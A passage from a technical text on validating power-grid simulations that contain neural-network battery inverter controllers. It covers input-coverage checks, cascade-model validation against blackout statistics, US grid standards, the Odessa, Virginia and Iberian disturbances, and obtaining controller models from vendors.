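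Predictive validation requires the modeller to use each embedded model only within the range where it was calibrated and tested. The whole simulation can still predict something new, because each embedded model's range is defined in that model's own variables. Oliver and colleagues give the example of a building whose shape and loads may be unlike those of any earlier building. The formula for the stress in its beams depends only on local conditions such as strain and temperature, so the simulation can extrapolate to the new building as long as those conditions stay within the formula's tested range.

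In a cascade, the power-flow equations meet this condition because they follow from physical law and a line's resistance does not depend on the depth of the dip. But many simulators treat voltages as smooth waves at close to the normal frequency, which is a poor approximation in the first milliseconds after a short circuit, and transformers behave differently at voltages well above normal. Engineers know these limits and can check the simulated state against them.

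The learned controller's range is the set of readings for which someone has compared its model with the real controller. In the deep dip, some plants by definition receive readings outside that range. The formula for how demand responds to voltage, which mattered a lot in the nine-bus experiments, has a similar problem.

The rules of protection relays are simple, but the modeller may have the wrong settings. A record in which a relay did nothing shows only that its threshold lies beyond the readings in that record. Gao, Feng and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this effect in *Flipping the Coins*, using a simulated 118-bus grid. They trained a small neural network to estimate each line's rating, the flow at which it trips, from simulated cascades alone. The typical error in the learned ratings was about 3% for lines that reached at least 80% of their rating, and about 5% over all lines. They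 explain that a cascade constrains a line's rating only when the line's loading comes close to it.

They also ran the simulator with untrained ratings, which were off by about 20%. It still reproduced the exact sequence of line trips in 83.5% of the test cases, mostly because 504 of the 600 cases involved no cascade. Its average error was about 80 times higher in the 67 severe cases than in the cases without a cascade. It is therefore hard to distinguish good protection settings from bad ones using only data from quiet conditions.

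An outage that lasts longer than those in the data may take a model of the links between sectors beyond its evidence. For example, a telephone company may know from short outages that its masts run for four hours on batteries, but calls increase in a long regional blackout and could drain the batteries sooner. The embedded model then lacks a variable for call traffic. Short outages would not reveal this omission, because the batteries never came close to running out.

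### The input-coverage check

For learned controllers, the modeller can turn the condition into a routine check:

1. Simulate the extreme case and log every input that each simulated controller receives, each time it acts. This includes signals from other equipment and anything the controller remembers from earlier readings.
2. Collect the inputs for which someone has compared the controller's model with the real controller, in operating records or on a test bench.
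3. Compare the two sets. List each logged input that the evidence does not cover, with the plant, the time and the megawatts involved.
4. Replace the controller's behaviour in those gaps with other possible behaviours, run the simulation again, and see whether the quantity of interest crosses the limit that would change the decision.

The vendor's training data do not belong in the second step. They help us judge whether the controller is likely to act sensibly, but not whether the simulation predicts what it will do.

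If the result stays on the same side of the limit in every run of the fourth step, the gap in the evidence does not matter for this decision. If some runs cross the limit, more simulation will not settle the question, and someone has to collect evidence in the gap, for instance by testing the real controller against a simulated dip.

The alternative behaviours in the fourth step should include at least tripping, freezing at the last output, and going to either end of the equipment's rating. The modeller should also try an oscillation, because forty plants that swing back and forth together can do more damage than forty plants stuck at any one level.

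The log comes from the simulation under test, so its values may be wrong. For example, the simulated voltage at a plant may be 0.82 when the real one would be 0.76, and the check would then wrongly count the plant as covered. One remedy is to treat plants close to the edge of the evidence as uncovered. Everything logged after the first uncovered input also depends on a guess about how that controller responded to it, so the earliest gap deserves the most attention.

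If the modeller has an exact copy of the controller, the check applies instead to the surrounding equipment, such as the sensors, inverter hardware and relays, and to the accuracy of the simulated voltages.

### Measuring coverage with many inputs

The comparison in the third step is easy with one input. If the records cover voltages from 0.80 to 1.10, then 0.40 is outside that range. But a real controller might receive ten readings (voltages and currents on three phases, frequency, the battery's charge and two instructions) and keep the last ten samples of each, which makes 100 numbers.

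Checking each input against its own recorded range is simple and catches single extreme values, but it misses unusual combinations. Low voltage and high frequency may both appear in the records without appearing together. Dividing each input's range into ten bands and checking whether any record has the same combination of bands would catch this. But ten inputs already make ten billion combinations, and with 100 inputs nearly every new reading, including the harmless ones, would have a combination that isn't in the records.

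Engineers therefore often measure how far a new input lies from the nearest records, after dividing each variable by its usual spread so that volts and hertz are comparable. The Mahalanobis distance also accounts for variables that normally rise and fall together. Density measures similarly estimate how many records lie near the new input.

When a model has many inputs, an extreme value in one of them can have little effect on the distance between a new state and the recorded ones. Suppose there are 100 inputs, independent and normally distributed, each scaled to a standard deviation of 1. Two ordinary records then lie about √200 ≈ 14.1 apart, give or take 1. If a new state has a voltage six standard deviations from its mean and is ordinary in the other 99 inputs, its typical distance from a record is about √235 ≈ 15.3. About one pair of ordinary records in nine is at least that far apart,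 so the distance gives little warning of a voltage that would be clearly extreme if checked on its own.

A large distance can also be a false alarm. A record-breaking hot day will raise the distance even if the controller barely uses the outdoor temperature it receives. And if three voltages have always been almost equal in the records, a tiny difference between them will produce a very large Mahalanobis distance.

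Distance is also a poor guide to how the equipment will behave, because two inputs can be close together but on either side of a switch in behaviour. An inverter, for example, changes mode when it saturates, meaning that it reaches a limit. *DynaSeek* (2026), which presents a method for working out inverter models from limited measurements, argues that reliable prediction under unseen disturbances requires describing these mode changes explicitly.

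A sensible compromise is to check every input's range separately and then measure distance in a few quantities that engineers have physical reasons to care about, such as the depth and length of the dip, the sudden shift in the timing of the voltage wave, and the speed of recovery. This can still fail if the list leaves out the quantity that matters. Oliver and colleagues call choosing such variables a significant challenge, and say that for many models nobody has defined an appropriate set.

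### The forty battery plants

In the battery example, 0.40 is the voltage near the short circuit, and the dip is shallower further away. Suppose the simulation predicts that no plant trips. In the log, 31 plants receive voltages below 0.80, where there is no evidence, and the other nine stay within the range of the records. The 31 plants supply 1,550 MW, and the grid can absorb a loss of only 1,200 MW. If all 31 trip, the cascade starts, so the prediction of safety depends on behaviour that nobody has observed.

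In a milder version of the dip, only 20 plants receive unseen voltages. The grid can withstand losing the 1,000 MW they supply, but a battery can do more harm than tripping would. If its controller switches it from full discharge to full charge, the plant goes from supplying 50 MW to drawing 50 MW, so the grid loses 100 MW instead of the 50 MW it would lose in a trip.

| Behaviour of the plants with unseen inputs | 31 plants | 20 plants |
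|---|---|---|
| Stay on as predicted | 0 MW | 0 MW |
| Trip | 1,550 MW | 1,000 MW |
| Swing from full discharge to full charge | 3,100 MW | 2,000 MW |

Such a swing is possible in principle. In the earlier two-network calculation, suppose the command is a fraction of rated power and N(0.40) is 1, meaning full discharge. If the weight c is −4, the second network's command at 0.40 is 1 − 2 = −1, meaning full charge. Capping the command at the plant's rating does not prevent this, because full charge is within the rating.

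If 16 of the 20 plants trip and four swing, the grid loses 1,200 MW, the most it can absorb. If a fifth plant swings instead of tripping, the loss rises to 1,250 MW and the cascade starts. The modeller must also rerun the simulation with each of these behaviours, because the changed flows could push some of the 20 covered plants below 0.80 as well.

Two parts of the written statement therefore need to change. The quantity of interest was the megawatts of battery output lost, which omits any power the plants start to draw, so it should become the net fall in battery power. The proposed cap of 1,200 MW also protects only against trips. If all forty plants were discharging at 30 MW and swung to full charge, net battery power would fall by 80 MW per plant, or 3,200 MW in total.

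### Recent work on correcting grid models

Research from 2025 and 2026 tries to close the gap between grid models and real equipment, mostly by fitting learned components to measurements or simulated data. The gap exists partly because manufacturers often do not disclose how their inverters' controls work, as Kwon, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) note in *Physics-Informed Learning of Proprietary Inverter Models for Grid Dynamic Studies*. They imitate such an inverter by combining physical equations with a neural network, and report better accuracy than purely data-driven methods in one case study. *DynaSeek* acknowledges that limited data and incomplete measurements still restrict how well such models carry over to other conditions.

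*A Novel Method for Differential-Algebraic Dynamic Model Discovery in Power Systems* (2026) derives a model of a conventional generator from a simulated short circuit at bus 15 of a 39-bus network, then tests it on a short circuit at bus 28, which it calls out-of-distribution. But a different fault location does not necessarily take the generator model outside the range it was fitted to. That depends on the voltages and currents at the generator, which may have been similar in the two faults. Both faults were also the same type of short circuit in the same simulated network.

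Gao and colleagues did not attempt such a test. Their method recovered 71% of the line trips in the test cascades, compared with 8.5% for untrained ratings. But the "true" cascades were simulated, and the same procedure generated both the training and the test cases. For example, total demand was between 65% and 75% of the base level in all of them, so the results do not show how the learned ratings would perform at 90%.

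Mukherjee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-Based Augmentation and Adaptation for Grid Sim-to-Real Model Discrepancy*, correct the output of the whole simulation. They trained three neural networks on the difference between an operator's model of a 68-bus grid and the "actual" grid, which was a second simulation with less inertia and weaker damping. The best network cut the total error by 88%. When they changed the actual grid, the corrections became less accurate, and they retrained the networks with 50 new recordings. The network that had been best was now the worst of the three. All the disturbances were sudden changes in load, with no short circuits. Mukherjee and colleagues warn that a correction trained in one operating regime may not stay accurate.

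For the battery problem, their method, like the δ term, also cannot directly predict how many plants trip, because it adds a correction to simulated angles, frequencies and voltages. Its networks also need the first second of the difference between the simulation and the real grid as input. Nobody has that data for a disturbance that has not happened, and the dip in the battery example is over after 150 milliseconds.

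## Comparing the simulation with disturbances on record

Most of the evidence that a grid model works comes from recorded disturbances. Modellers can try to reproduce one event in detail, or they can compare the pattern of many simulated outages with the pattern of many real ones. Both methods have weaknesses, and several disturbances since 2021 surprised grid operators in ways that neither method would have revealed beforehand.

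### Five kinds of check

A working group of the IEEE, the professional body for electrical engineers, reviewed the options for simulators of cascading failure. In *Benchmarking and Validation of Cascading Failure Analysis Tools*, Bialek, Ciapessoni, Cirio and colleagues (2016) list five:

- **Internal checks.** Engineers judge whether the simulator's assumptions are realistic enough for the question. A study of overloads, for instance, needs a model of power flow, because a map of which lines connect to which is not enough.
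- **Comparison with real data.** Engineers compare simulated cascades with real ones, either event by event or through their statistics.
- **Comparison between tools.** Engineers run two simulators on the same starting outages and see how far the resulting sequences overlap.
- **Reproducibility.** The same method and data should lead to similar conclusions each time, and minor changes in the data should not produce dramatically different results.
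- **Sensitivity analysis.** Engineers vary the inputs to find the ones that change the outcome, and concentrate their checking on those.

Reproducibility takes more computing than it might seem, because many cascade simulators are partly random. Suppose 2% of the runs from a given starting state end in a large blackout. A batch of 100 runs then has a 13% chance of containing no large blackouts, which could lead a modeller to report that the state was safe. A batch of 10,000 runs would contain about 200, with a standard deviation of 14.

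Only comparison with real data tests a simulator against something other than a simulator. Comparisons between tools are still useful for finding where the assumptions matter. Bialek and colleagues describe a test of the Italian tool PRACTICE against a detailed dynamic model of Italy's high-voltage grid. The two sets of outages matched well in the early stages of each cascade, when slow overloads were the main cause, and poorly in the later stages. *Quantitative comparison of cascading failure models for risk-based decision making* reports a similar pattern for the Manchester model and OPA, which identified similar sets of critical lines and generators but gave very different risk estimates when the grid was under high stress. Simulators therefore tend to disagree most in the conditions with the fewest data to check them against.

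### Why reproducing one blackout is not enough

On 10 August 1996 a cascading power failure in western North America cut off 30,390 MW of demand and affected 7.5 million customers. Engineers later reproduced it in a commercial simulator, but only after substantially adjusting the models of individual components, according to Bialek and colleagues. The exercise showed which component models were wrong, but it was much weaker evidence that the adjusted simulator would predict the next blackout.

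A simulation can fail to reproduce a recorded cascade partly because cascades contain many thresholds. If a line trips at 1,000 MW and the real flow was 1,005 MW, the line tripped and its power moved to neighbouring lines. A simulated flow of 995 MW would leave the line in service, so an error of 1% produces a different cascade. Bialek and colleagues point out that even the real grid can respond differently to similar faults on different days. They consider an exact match with a past sequence too strict a requirement, and suggest that an experienced engineer might instead judge whether the simulated sequence is plausible.

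An exact match can also be too easy to achieve. To reproduce a blackout, modellers usually have to tune thresholds and settings until the simulated sequence of events agrees with the recorded one. A model of a large grid has thousands of such settings, and a blackout report may list a few dozen events, so many combinations of settings will give the right sequence but can predict different outcomes for the next fault. Dai and colleagues wrote in 2022 that it was still an open question whether such tuning makes a simulator more useful for decisions about other blackouts. Few people can investigate this, because complete records of blackouts are rare and often confidential.

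### Comparing the statistics of many outages

Modellers can instead ignore the order of events and check whether the simulator produces small and large cascades in the right proportions. They start it from many different states and outages, then compare the distribution of cascade sizes with the historical one.

One of the two things researchers usually compare is the distribution of blackout sizes, measured by the power lost. The historical distribution has a heavy tail, meaning that very large blackouts are rarer than small ones but much more common than a bell-shaped curve would suggest. Bialek and colleagues say that a tool that can't at least roughly reproduce this tail is not valid for long cascades.

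The other is propagation, written λ, which describes how strongly outages lead to further outages. Analysts group line outages that happened close together in time into cascades, divide each cascade into generations, and compute

λᵢ = (outages in generation i) / (outages in generation i − 1)

over all the cascades together. Suppose a set of invented cascades begins with 1,200 line outages, followed by 240 in the next generation and 96 in the one after. Then λ is 240/1,200 = 0.2 for the first step and 96/240 = 0.4 for the second, so cascades that survive the first step are more likely to continue. In real outage data from the Bonneville Power Administration (BPA), which runs much of the transmission grid in the US Northwest, propagation rises in this way and then levels off.

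Bialek and colleagues say that a simulation is not validated if its statistics differ greatly from the historical ones. They consider a good match a positive indication, but not proof that the simulation is valid.

### The OPA model and the western grid

The longest-running attempt at this kind of validation is for OPA, a blackout model. In *Validating the OPA cascading blackout model on a 19402 bus transmission network* (2019), Carreras, Reynolds-Barredo and colleagues tested it on the grid of western North America.

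OPA works on two timescales. On each simulated day, every line has a small probability p₀ of failing at random. After a failure, the program recalculates the power flows and adjusts generation and demand, and any line that was overloaded in the process fails with probability p₁. This repeats until no more lines fail. Over simulated years, demand grows by about 2% a year, and the program raises the capacity of lines that were involved in blackouts, much as utilities upgrade weak points. OPA is therefore meant to estimate risk over decades, and Carreras and colleagues say it does not address short-term risk on a fixed grid.

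NERC's national blackout records gave the power lost. One western utility's log of 8,864 line outages over ten years gave the number of lines lost in each cascade and the propagation. Carreras and colleagues had to assume that this utility was representative of the whole region.

They had three models of the same grid, with 1,553, 2,504 and 19,402 buses. They tuned the settings on the smallest, running it for 200,000 simulated days, and found several combinations that matched the data reasonably well. They chose one and scaled its two probabilities, p₀ and p₁, to the larger networks in inverse proportion to the number of lines. The 2,504-bus network then matched the historical distributions too, but they wrote that the comparison "fails fairly badly" on the 19,402-bus network.

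The mismatch came from the shape of the network. Most lines in the smaller models belong to a mesh, in which power can take several routes. In the largest model, 56% of the lines belong to tree-like branches, compared with 11% in the smallest. When a branch line fails, everything beyond it loses power. Carreras and colleagues confirmed this cause by collapsing the branches into single points, which restored the match. They then returned to the full network and cut p₁ for the branch lines to a tenth of its value. With this change, the distributions of blackout size and of lines lost per blackout agreed very well with the data. The final runs took 50 days of computing.

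This is better evidence than the reproduction of a single blackout, because changing one number, for which there was a physical explanation, restored the match on two different measures. But Carreras and colleagues fitted that number to the same historical data they compared with the results, and they held back no outages for a separate test. No one measured the probability p₁ on a real line, either. The researchers' scaling rule gives an overloaded line about a 3% chance of failing in the smallest model and 0.3% in the largest, although adding detail to a model doesn't change how a real line behaves.

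In *Calibration of Cascading Failure Simulation Models for Power System Risk Assessment*, Gjorgiev, Li and Sansavini explicitly tuned a cascade simulator of the same western system. They used optimisation to choose the power flow at which each line or transformer trips, minimising the difference between the simulated and historical distributions of blackouts. They reached good agreement and concluded that this supports using such simulators to assess risk. The agreement shows that some set of thresholds can produce the historical distribution, but not that these are the real thresholds. A test on blackouts left out of the optimisation would be more informative.

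Yang, Nishikawa and Motter (2017), in *Small vulnerable sets determine large network cascades in power grids*, validated a third simulator with western data. They grouped the same log of 8,864 outages into 5,227 cascades and simulated a million events, drawing the number of initial failures from the distribution in the log. The simulated and real distributions of lines lost agreed well. For power lost, they compared the largest simulated cascades with national records from 1984 to 2006, which include 93 blackouts of more than 300 MW. Their network models describe the grid between 2008 and 2013, so the comparison assumes that blackout sizes changed little as the grid changed.

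### What a statistical match leaves out

All three simulators calculate flows with the DC approximation, which makes large networks quick to solve. As Yang and colleagues explain, it ignores line resistance and assumes that every voltage is close to normal. The simulators therefore cannot represent a voltage dip. They would match the historical statistics equally well whether the forty battery plants in the earlier example stay connected at 0.40 of normal voltage or trip together. That match therefore does not support the battery prediction, and neither does the plants' output in mild dips.

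A simulator that models voltages and dynamics, such as COSMIC, does better in this respect. Song and colleagues found that COSMIC also produced heavy-tailed blackout sizes in 1,200 random double outages on a 2,383-bus network. As on the nine-bus network, the formula for demand affected the results, and one common choice, constant impedance, gave consistently smaller blackouts than the others. Because OPA and COSMIC are very different simulators and both can produce a heavy tail, a heavy tail is weak evidence that the details of either are right.

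Blackout records also take a long time to show a change in the rate of large blackouts. The records that Yang and colleagues used contain 93 blackouts over 300 MW, about four a year. If new equipment doubled the rate to eight, a single year would barely reveal the change, because a year with eight or more would still occur about 5% of the time at the old rate. Changes in the rate of rarer blackouts are much harder to detect. If a kind of blackout that used to happen once in ten years became twice as frequent, one would expect two in the next decade, but two or more would happen 26% of the time at the old rate.

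### The comparison that the US standard requires

Since grid operators can't wait for large blackouts, regulators require them to learn from smaller disturbances. NERC's standard MOD-033-3, which FERC approved in February 2026, requires planning coordinators, the organisations that maintain the planning model for a region, to make two comparisons at least once every 24 months. FERC describes the first as comparing the steady-state model with the actual flows on the system. The second compares the dynamic model with the system's actual response to a local event. The standard also requires the operators who hold the measurements to supply them.

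The rule leaves coordinators much freedom. Under an April 2025 draft of NERC's *MOD-033-3* (2025), a coordinator that has had no suitable local event within 24 months uses the next one that occurs. An earlier version, NERC's *MOD-033-1* (2014), required each coordinator to write its own guidelines for deciding when a difference is unacceptable and how to resolve it. Where coordinators write their own guidelines, they can meet the rule with a mild event and a generous tolerance, so the tolerance should come from the decision, as in the battery example.

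According to NERC's *Technical Rationale* (2025), the standard stems from a FERC directive that engineers should simulate actual events and, if the results are not accurate enough, modify the model until they are. This is sensible maintenance, but an event no longer tests a model that has been modified to match it. If the modeller changed the wrong component, the simulation now contains two errors that cancel in that event.

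The 24-month comparison covers a whole region. Shetye, Jang and Overbye noted in *System Dynamic Model Validation using Real-Time Models and PMU Data* (2018) that several papers dealt with individual components but few considered the whole system model. Errors are hard to trace to their source because there are so many component models.

Engineers can validate the model of a single plant with a simpler method called play-in. A recorder at the plant's connection to the grid logs voltage, frequency, real power, and reactive power, which supports voltage but does no work. The engineer feeds the recorded voltage and frequency into the plant model and compares the model's power output with the recorded power. Yang (2016), an engineer at BPA, says BPA has installed such recorders since 1996. Etingov (2026), of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, presented a tool that automates the whole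 process, including adjusting the model's parameters.

Play-in cannot test how plants interact, because the model's response cannot change the recorded voltage. On the real grid, forty battery plants that all respond to a voltage dip also change that voltage, and might start to oscillate with one another.

### Recorders at inverter-based plants

Comparing a simulation with a real disturbance requires recordings of that disturbance. FERC's directive that owners of inverter-based plants install recorders led to the NERC standard PRC-028. It calls for three kinds of data: a timed log of events such as breaker operations and inverter fault codes, a detailed recording of the voltage and current waveforms around a fault, and a continuous record, sampled less often, of how the plant behaves over the following seconds. The registration threshold is 20 MVA for plants connected at 60 kV or more, so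 a 50 MW battery plant would normally be covered.

The fault codes matter most when a plant trips. A waveform recording shows that the output fell to zero, but many protection functions could have caused that, and a modeller who guesses the wrong one will put the wrong threshold into the model. For a learned controller, the modeller also needs the inputs that the neural network received at each step, to determine whether a dip tested the network on new kinds of input. An owner could log these inputs, but equipment built to record plant faults may not.

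Comparing a simulation with recordings also requires a suitable simulator. Etingov notes that bulk planning models may miss fast controls and protection actions, and says engineers should check them against electromagnetic transient (EMT) models for severe events. EMT models compute the waveforms themselves in steps of microseconds. NERC's separate standard for plant models sets out who must supply them.

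### What the models would have predicted

Past surprises give a rough test of whether comparing a simulation with earlier disturbances would have been enough. All four events below involved conventional automatic controls, so any lesson for learned controllers is an inference.

| Event | What the grid lost | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Odessa, Texas, May 2021 | 1,112 MW of solar, 1,340 MW of generation in total | Inverter controls and protection |
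| Odessa, Texas, June 2022 | 1,711 MW of solar, 2,555 MW in total | Inverter controls and protection |
| Northern Virginia, July 2024 | About 1,500 MW of demand, mostly data centres | Backup power systems that count voltage dips |
| Spain and Portugal, April 2025 | Supply to the whole mainland of both countries | Spreading disconnections from high voltage |

**Odessa.** NERC and the Texas Reliability Entity investigated both Texas events. In 2021 a single-phase fault at a gas-fired plant cleared normally, and 192 MW of conventional generation disconnected. Solar plants as far as 200 miles away then reduced their output, although the fault had not disconnected any of them. The largest cause, responsible for 389 MW, was inverters shutting down after they lost synchronization with the grid voltage. Others tripped on brief high voltages, or stopped supplying current during the voltage dip and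 were slow to resume.

A simulation that kept all the solar plants connected would have predicted a loss of 192 MW, about a seventh of the actual loss. The investigators found that the plants' models did not represent the behaviour that caused the reductions. Some models had wrong or missing settings. But some of the protection reacts to the instantaneous waveform, which conventional planning simulators do not compute, so better settings alone would not have helped there.

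The June 2022 event started with another ordinary fault in the same part of Texas. This time conventional plants lost 844 MW and solar plants twice that. The total came within about 200 MW of the 2,750 MW loss that the Texas grid is planned to withstand. Unlike in 2021, the largest cause was inverters tripping on instantaneous overcurrent, which accounted for 459 MW. A modeller who had corrected the simulation after 2021 only for the loss of timing would have reproduced the first event but missed most of the second. Tuning a model to one event therefore gives limited assurance about the next, even when the next happens a year later in the same region with the same kind of plant.

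**Data centres in Virginia.** On 10 July 2024 a surge arrester failed on a 230 kV line in the area run by PJM, a grid operator in the eastern United States. Automatic equipment tried several times to restore the line, which produced six faults in 82 seconds. Nearby voltages fell to 25–40% of normal during the faults. About 1,500 MW of demand, mostly data centres, switched to its own backup supply. NERC's review found that the utility's equipment had disconnected none of it. Many of the backup systems counted the voltage dips, and after three within a minute they moved the load to backup power until someone reconnected it by hand.

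When the data centres disconnected, the grid had too much generation for its remaining demand. The frequency rose only to about 60.05 Hz, but operators had to take equipment out of service to bring the voltage down. Grid operators had not anticipated that so much demand would disconnect at once. A planning study usually simulates one fault and the seconds that follow, so even a model with accurate dip thresholds would have shown the data centres staying connected, because it would have left out their memory of previous dips. A learned controller that keeps its recent readings also has a memory, and testing its model with one dip at a time would miss the effect of earlier dips in the same way.

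**Spain and Portugal.** On 28 April 2025, generators across southern Spain disconnected because of high voltage, and within about half a minute the mainland grids of Spain and Portugal had collapsed. A Spanish government committee reported on the blackout in June, and an expert panel of the association of European grid operators published its factual findings in October. Generators that disconnect stop absorbing reactive power, and lines that carry less power produce more reactive power. Both effects raise the voltage, which disconnects more generators.

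The models already contained the relevant equations, since any dynamic simulator with voltages can represent this feedback, but they could not predict how the plants would behave. The government committee found that several conventional plants that were supposed to hold down the voltage had absorbed less reactive power than the rules required, and that some generators had disconnected before the voltage reached the limit at which they were allowed to. It also found that the grid operator, Red Eléctrica, had scheduled few such plants for that day and had decided not to replace one that became unavailable the evening before. The planning studies had therefore found the remaining plants sufficient. Red Eléctrica has blamed the plants' performance, while the generating companies blame the scheduling. On either account, a study that assumed every plant followed the rules would have been too optimistic.

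These cases show that grid models can be wrong in different ways. At Odessa, the simulators could not compute some of the causes. In Virginia, the model lacked a behaviour of the customers' equipment, and in Spain the equations were adequate but the assumptions about compliance were not. The cases cannot show how often grid models are wrong, because investigators write long reports about surprises and do not publish comparable reports on faults that went as the simulation predicted.

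The two Odessa events also show that an ordinary fault can expose a serious error in a model. Both began with the kind of fault that grids experience regularly, and a modeller could have learned a great deal from them without waiting for a regional collapse.

### When new controllers replace the old ones

Recordings made before a software update still support the model of the lines, but they provide little evidence about the updated controllers.

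Suppose the plants went through 30 recorded dips in five years without a trip. If the dips are independent and each has the same probability p of tripping the plants, the chance of seeing no trips is (1 − p)³⁰. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the largest p that is still reasonably consistent with the record, about 10%. If the controllers were updated eight months ago and only four dips have happened since, the equation becomes (1 − p)⁴ = 0.05, and the limit rises to about 53%.

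Identical plants respond alike, so the forty observations from one dip are nearly the same observation repeated and should not be counted separately. Counting them separately would turn four dips at forty plants into 160 observations, and the same formula would then give a misleadingly low limit of about 2%. Even the 53% limit applies only to dips like the four recorded ones, not to a dip to 0.40.

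Pooling outages from many years hides changes in how the grid responds to disturbances. The OPA model lets the grid change only by adding capacity in response to growing demand and past blackouts, so it cannot represent thousands of megawatts of equipment that starts responding to voltage by a new rule. If a simulator matches the distribution of outages from 1984 to 2006, that is evidence only that it can describe a grid with almost no large solar or battery plants. A learned controller makes the problem worse because retraining can change its response everywhere at once, with no visible change in the equipment.

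Disturbances recorded under the old software can still count after an update if someone has compared the two versions over the full range of inputs and found that they behave alike, for instance by running both on the same recorded and invented dips. Without that comparison, the modeller should restart the count of relevant disturbances at each update.

### Freezing the model and scoring its predictions

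The tuning problem has a straightforward remedy, although MOD-033-3 does not require it. The modeller freezes the simulation, publishes what it predicts, and scores it on the next disturbance, which it cannot have been tuned to match. For the battery plants this could work as follows:

1. The modeller stores a dated copy of the whole simulation, including the controller model, relay settings and demand model, and publishes a digital fingerprint of the files. Any later change to the files would change the fingerprint. Confidential files can stay with the regulator.
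2. The modeller states in advance which disturbances will count, such as every dip below 0.85 at any of the forty plants.
3. For a list of possible faults, the modeller publishes the expected loss in megawatts and the probability that the plants trip as a group.
4. After a qualifying disturbance, the modeller enters only what nobody could have known beforehand, such as the flows just before the fault and its location and duration, and runs the frozen simulation without further adjustment.
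5. Someone other than the modeller compares the result with the recordings and publishes the score, whether it is good or bad.

The second step prevents the modeller from picking an event that makes the simulation look good. The fourth step is the easiest to abuse, because the modeller could adjust an unmeasured quantity, such as the composition of demand, to improve the match. The modeller can limit this by writing down in advance which inputs may change and which instrument or record will supply each.

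The Brier score is a common way to score a predicted probability. It is (p − o)², where p is the predicted probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Suppose one modeller gives a group trip a probability of 2% and another gives it 30%. If the plants stay connected, the scores are 0.0004 and 0.09, which slightly favours the first modeller. If they trip, the scores are 0.96 and 0.49, and the first modeller scores much worse for having nearly ruled it out.

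An obvious baseline for the score is the forecast that nothing will trip. That forecast is right in most disturbances, so a simulation that scores no better gives no evidence that its controller model contributes anything. At Odessa in 2021, a simulation that kept every solar plant connected would have made this forecast. Scores should also be reported separately for mild and severe dips, because otherwise many successes on mild dips will hide the more important failures on severe ones.

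The main weakness of this method is that it is slow, so it can't help an operator who has to decide tonight. If ten years of records contain no dip below 0.80, the same calculation as before puts the rate of such dips at no more than about 0.3 a year, and it may be far lower. The average wait for one would then be at least about three years, and the vendor will probably have updated the software by then. A dip to 0.40 while all forty plants are at full power could take much longer.

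Comparing the simulation with recorded disturbances can expose a poor model early, because ordinary faults happen every year. If the frozen simulation misjudges the plants' response to a voltage dip to 0.82 per unit, the operator has good reason to distrust its prediction at 0.40. If it gets several such dips right, the operator can trust it more within that range, but the prediction at 0.40 still needs other evidence.

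## Obtaining the controller and its documentation from the vendor

The operating records contain no dip below 0.80, but the vendor has the software that will respond to one. Vendors often supply much less than an exact copy of the software, and regulators wrote the rules on what a plant's owner must provide mainly with conventional controls in mind.

### Four forms of the model

The least a vendor can supply is a generic library model, a published set of equations that comes with the simulation program and fits many makes of equipment once the owner has adjusted its settings. Anyone can read it, and it runs quickly. But a library model of the battery plants would replace the neural network with a conventional control loop. The owner might adjust the settings until the two agree closely in mild dips, but at 0.40 the modeller would learn only how the conventional loop behaves. Even for ordinary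 inverters, NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard* (2025), a non-binding explanation of the standard MOD-026-2, notes that these simplified models leave out the product's real code and often rest on engineering judgement.

Alternatively, the vendor can compile the product's code into an encrypted file that the simulator calls at each step. The modeller can run this black-box model but not read it. If the file contains the installed network, it gives the product's own response at 0.40. But the modeller learns only about the inputs tried. Runs at voltages 0.05 apart would miss a fault that appears only between 0.43 and 0.44. Trying all ten billion combinations of ten inputs, with ten values each, would take about 317 years at one second per run.

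Readable code removes this problem for a conventional controller, because an engineer can find every threshold, timer and change of mode in it. It helps much less with a neural network, because the code that runs the network is a short loop of multiplications and additions, and the weights determine the behaviour. The code does show everything around the network, such as how the software scales the inputs and when it overrides the output.

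The most useful thing to have is the trained network itself, with all its weights. Take the second network from the earlier calculation, with c = −4, and suppose that N(v) is 1 (full discharge) at every voltage from 0.40 to 0.90. Its command is then

1 − 4 × max(0, 0.90 − v)

Over that range the max term lies between 0 and 0.5, so the command lies between −1 and 1. The command is negative, so the battery charges, at any voltage below 0.65. This analysis covers every voltage in the range, which no number of separate runs could do.

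Software can do the same for a large network by passing a range of values through each layer. The bounds it produces can be far too wide, because simple versions of the method treat related quantities as if they varied independently. For example, if h is the max term and the network also contains a term +4h, the +4h cancels the −4h exactly and the command is always 1. The software bounds the two terms separately, so it reports a range from −1 to 3. A safe network can therefore fail such a check, although an unsafe one cannot pass it.

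The weights alone do not determine whether a plant stays connected, because a relay outside the controller can disconnect the battery whatever the network commands. The modeller also needs proof that the copy matches the product. The vendor can publish a digital fingerprint of the weights file, which the plant's owner can compare with the file installed on site. If the product stores its weights with fewer digits than the copy, the vendor should supply the rounded weights, because a small rounding difference can matter near a trip threshold.

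### What the American standards ask for

FERC issued Order No. 901 in October 2023, after a series of disturbances in which inverter-based plants cut their output. The order directed NERC to write standards on data sharing, model validation, planning and operational studies, and plant performance. According to *IBR Standards Under FERC Order 901* (Henry, 2026), FERC approved the modelling standards on 19 February 2026, with phased compliance dates. NERC was then aiming to file the remaining standards, on studies, by 4 November 2026.

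MOD-032-2 covers the data used in planning models. Planning coordinators and the transmission planners who study future grid conditions jointly decide what data they need, and owners supply the data. According to FERC, owners submit library models, models written for a particular product, or both. The standard therefore does not by itself require anyone to supply a model built from the product's code.

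MOD-026-2 goes further. It requires owners to provide a verified and validated model of the smooth-wave kind used in most planning studies, and owners of registered inverter-based plants must also provide an EMT model. NERC explains how the evidence for the EMT model is supposed to build up:

1. The manufacturer's tests on a single inverter, in a factory or with hardware wired to a simulation, show whether the model of that inverter responds as the equipment does.
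2. The owner combines the inverter models with a model of the plant's central controller and compares the result with a staged test or a recorded disturbance.
3. The owner simulates severe faults with both the EMT model and the simpler model, and uses the first to check the second.

NERC justifies the last step by arguing that a simulation can push a plant to the edge of stable operation and beyond, into conditions that manufacturers would not test. This is reasonable if the EMT model contains the product's own code. If the model contains an engineer's approximation instead, its results beyond the tested conditions are extrapolations.

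The standard leaves this choice largely to the planner. According to NERC, planners may demand the actual code or hardware benchmarks, and may forbid generic blocks in place of the manufacturer's own. They may also ask for a description of each trip code, so that the modeller can see why a simulated plant disconnected. For the battery grid, using these options is probably the most valuable step the planner can take under the standard. Planners also need to specify the software version and time steps that a compiled model must accept, so that it will run. NERC warns that a model can work when connected to an idealised grid and fail inside a large one.

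### Clause 10 and the Australian rules

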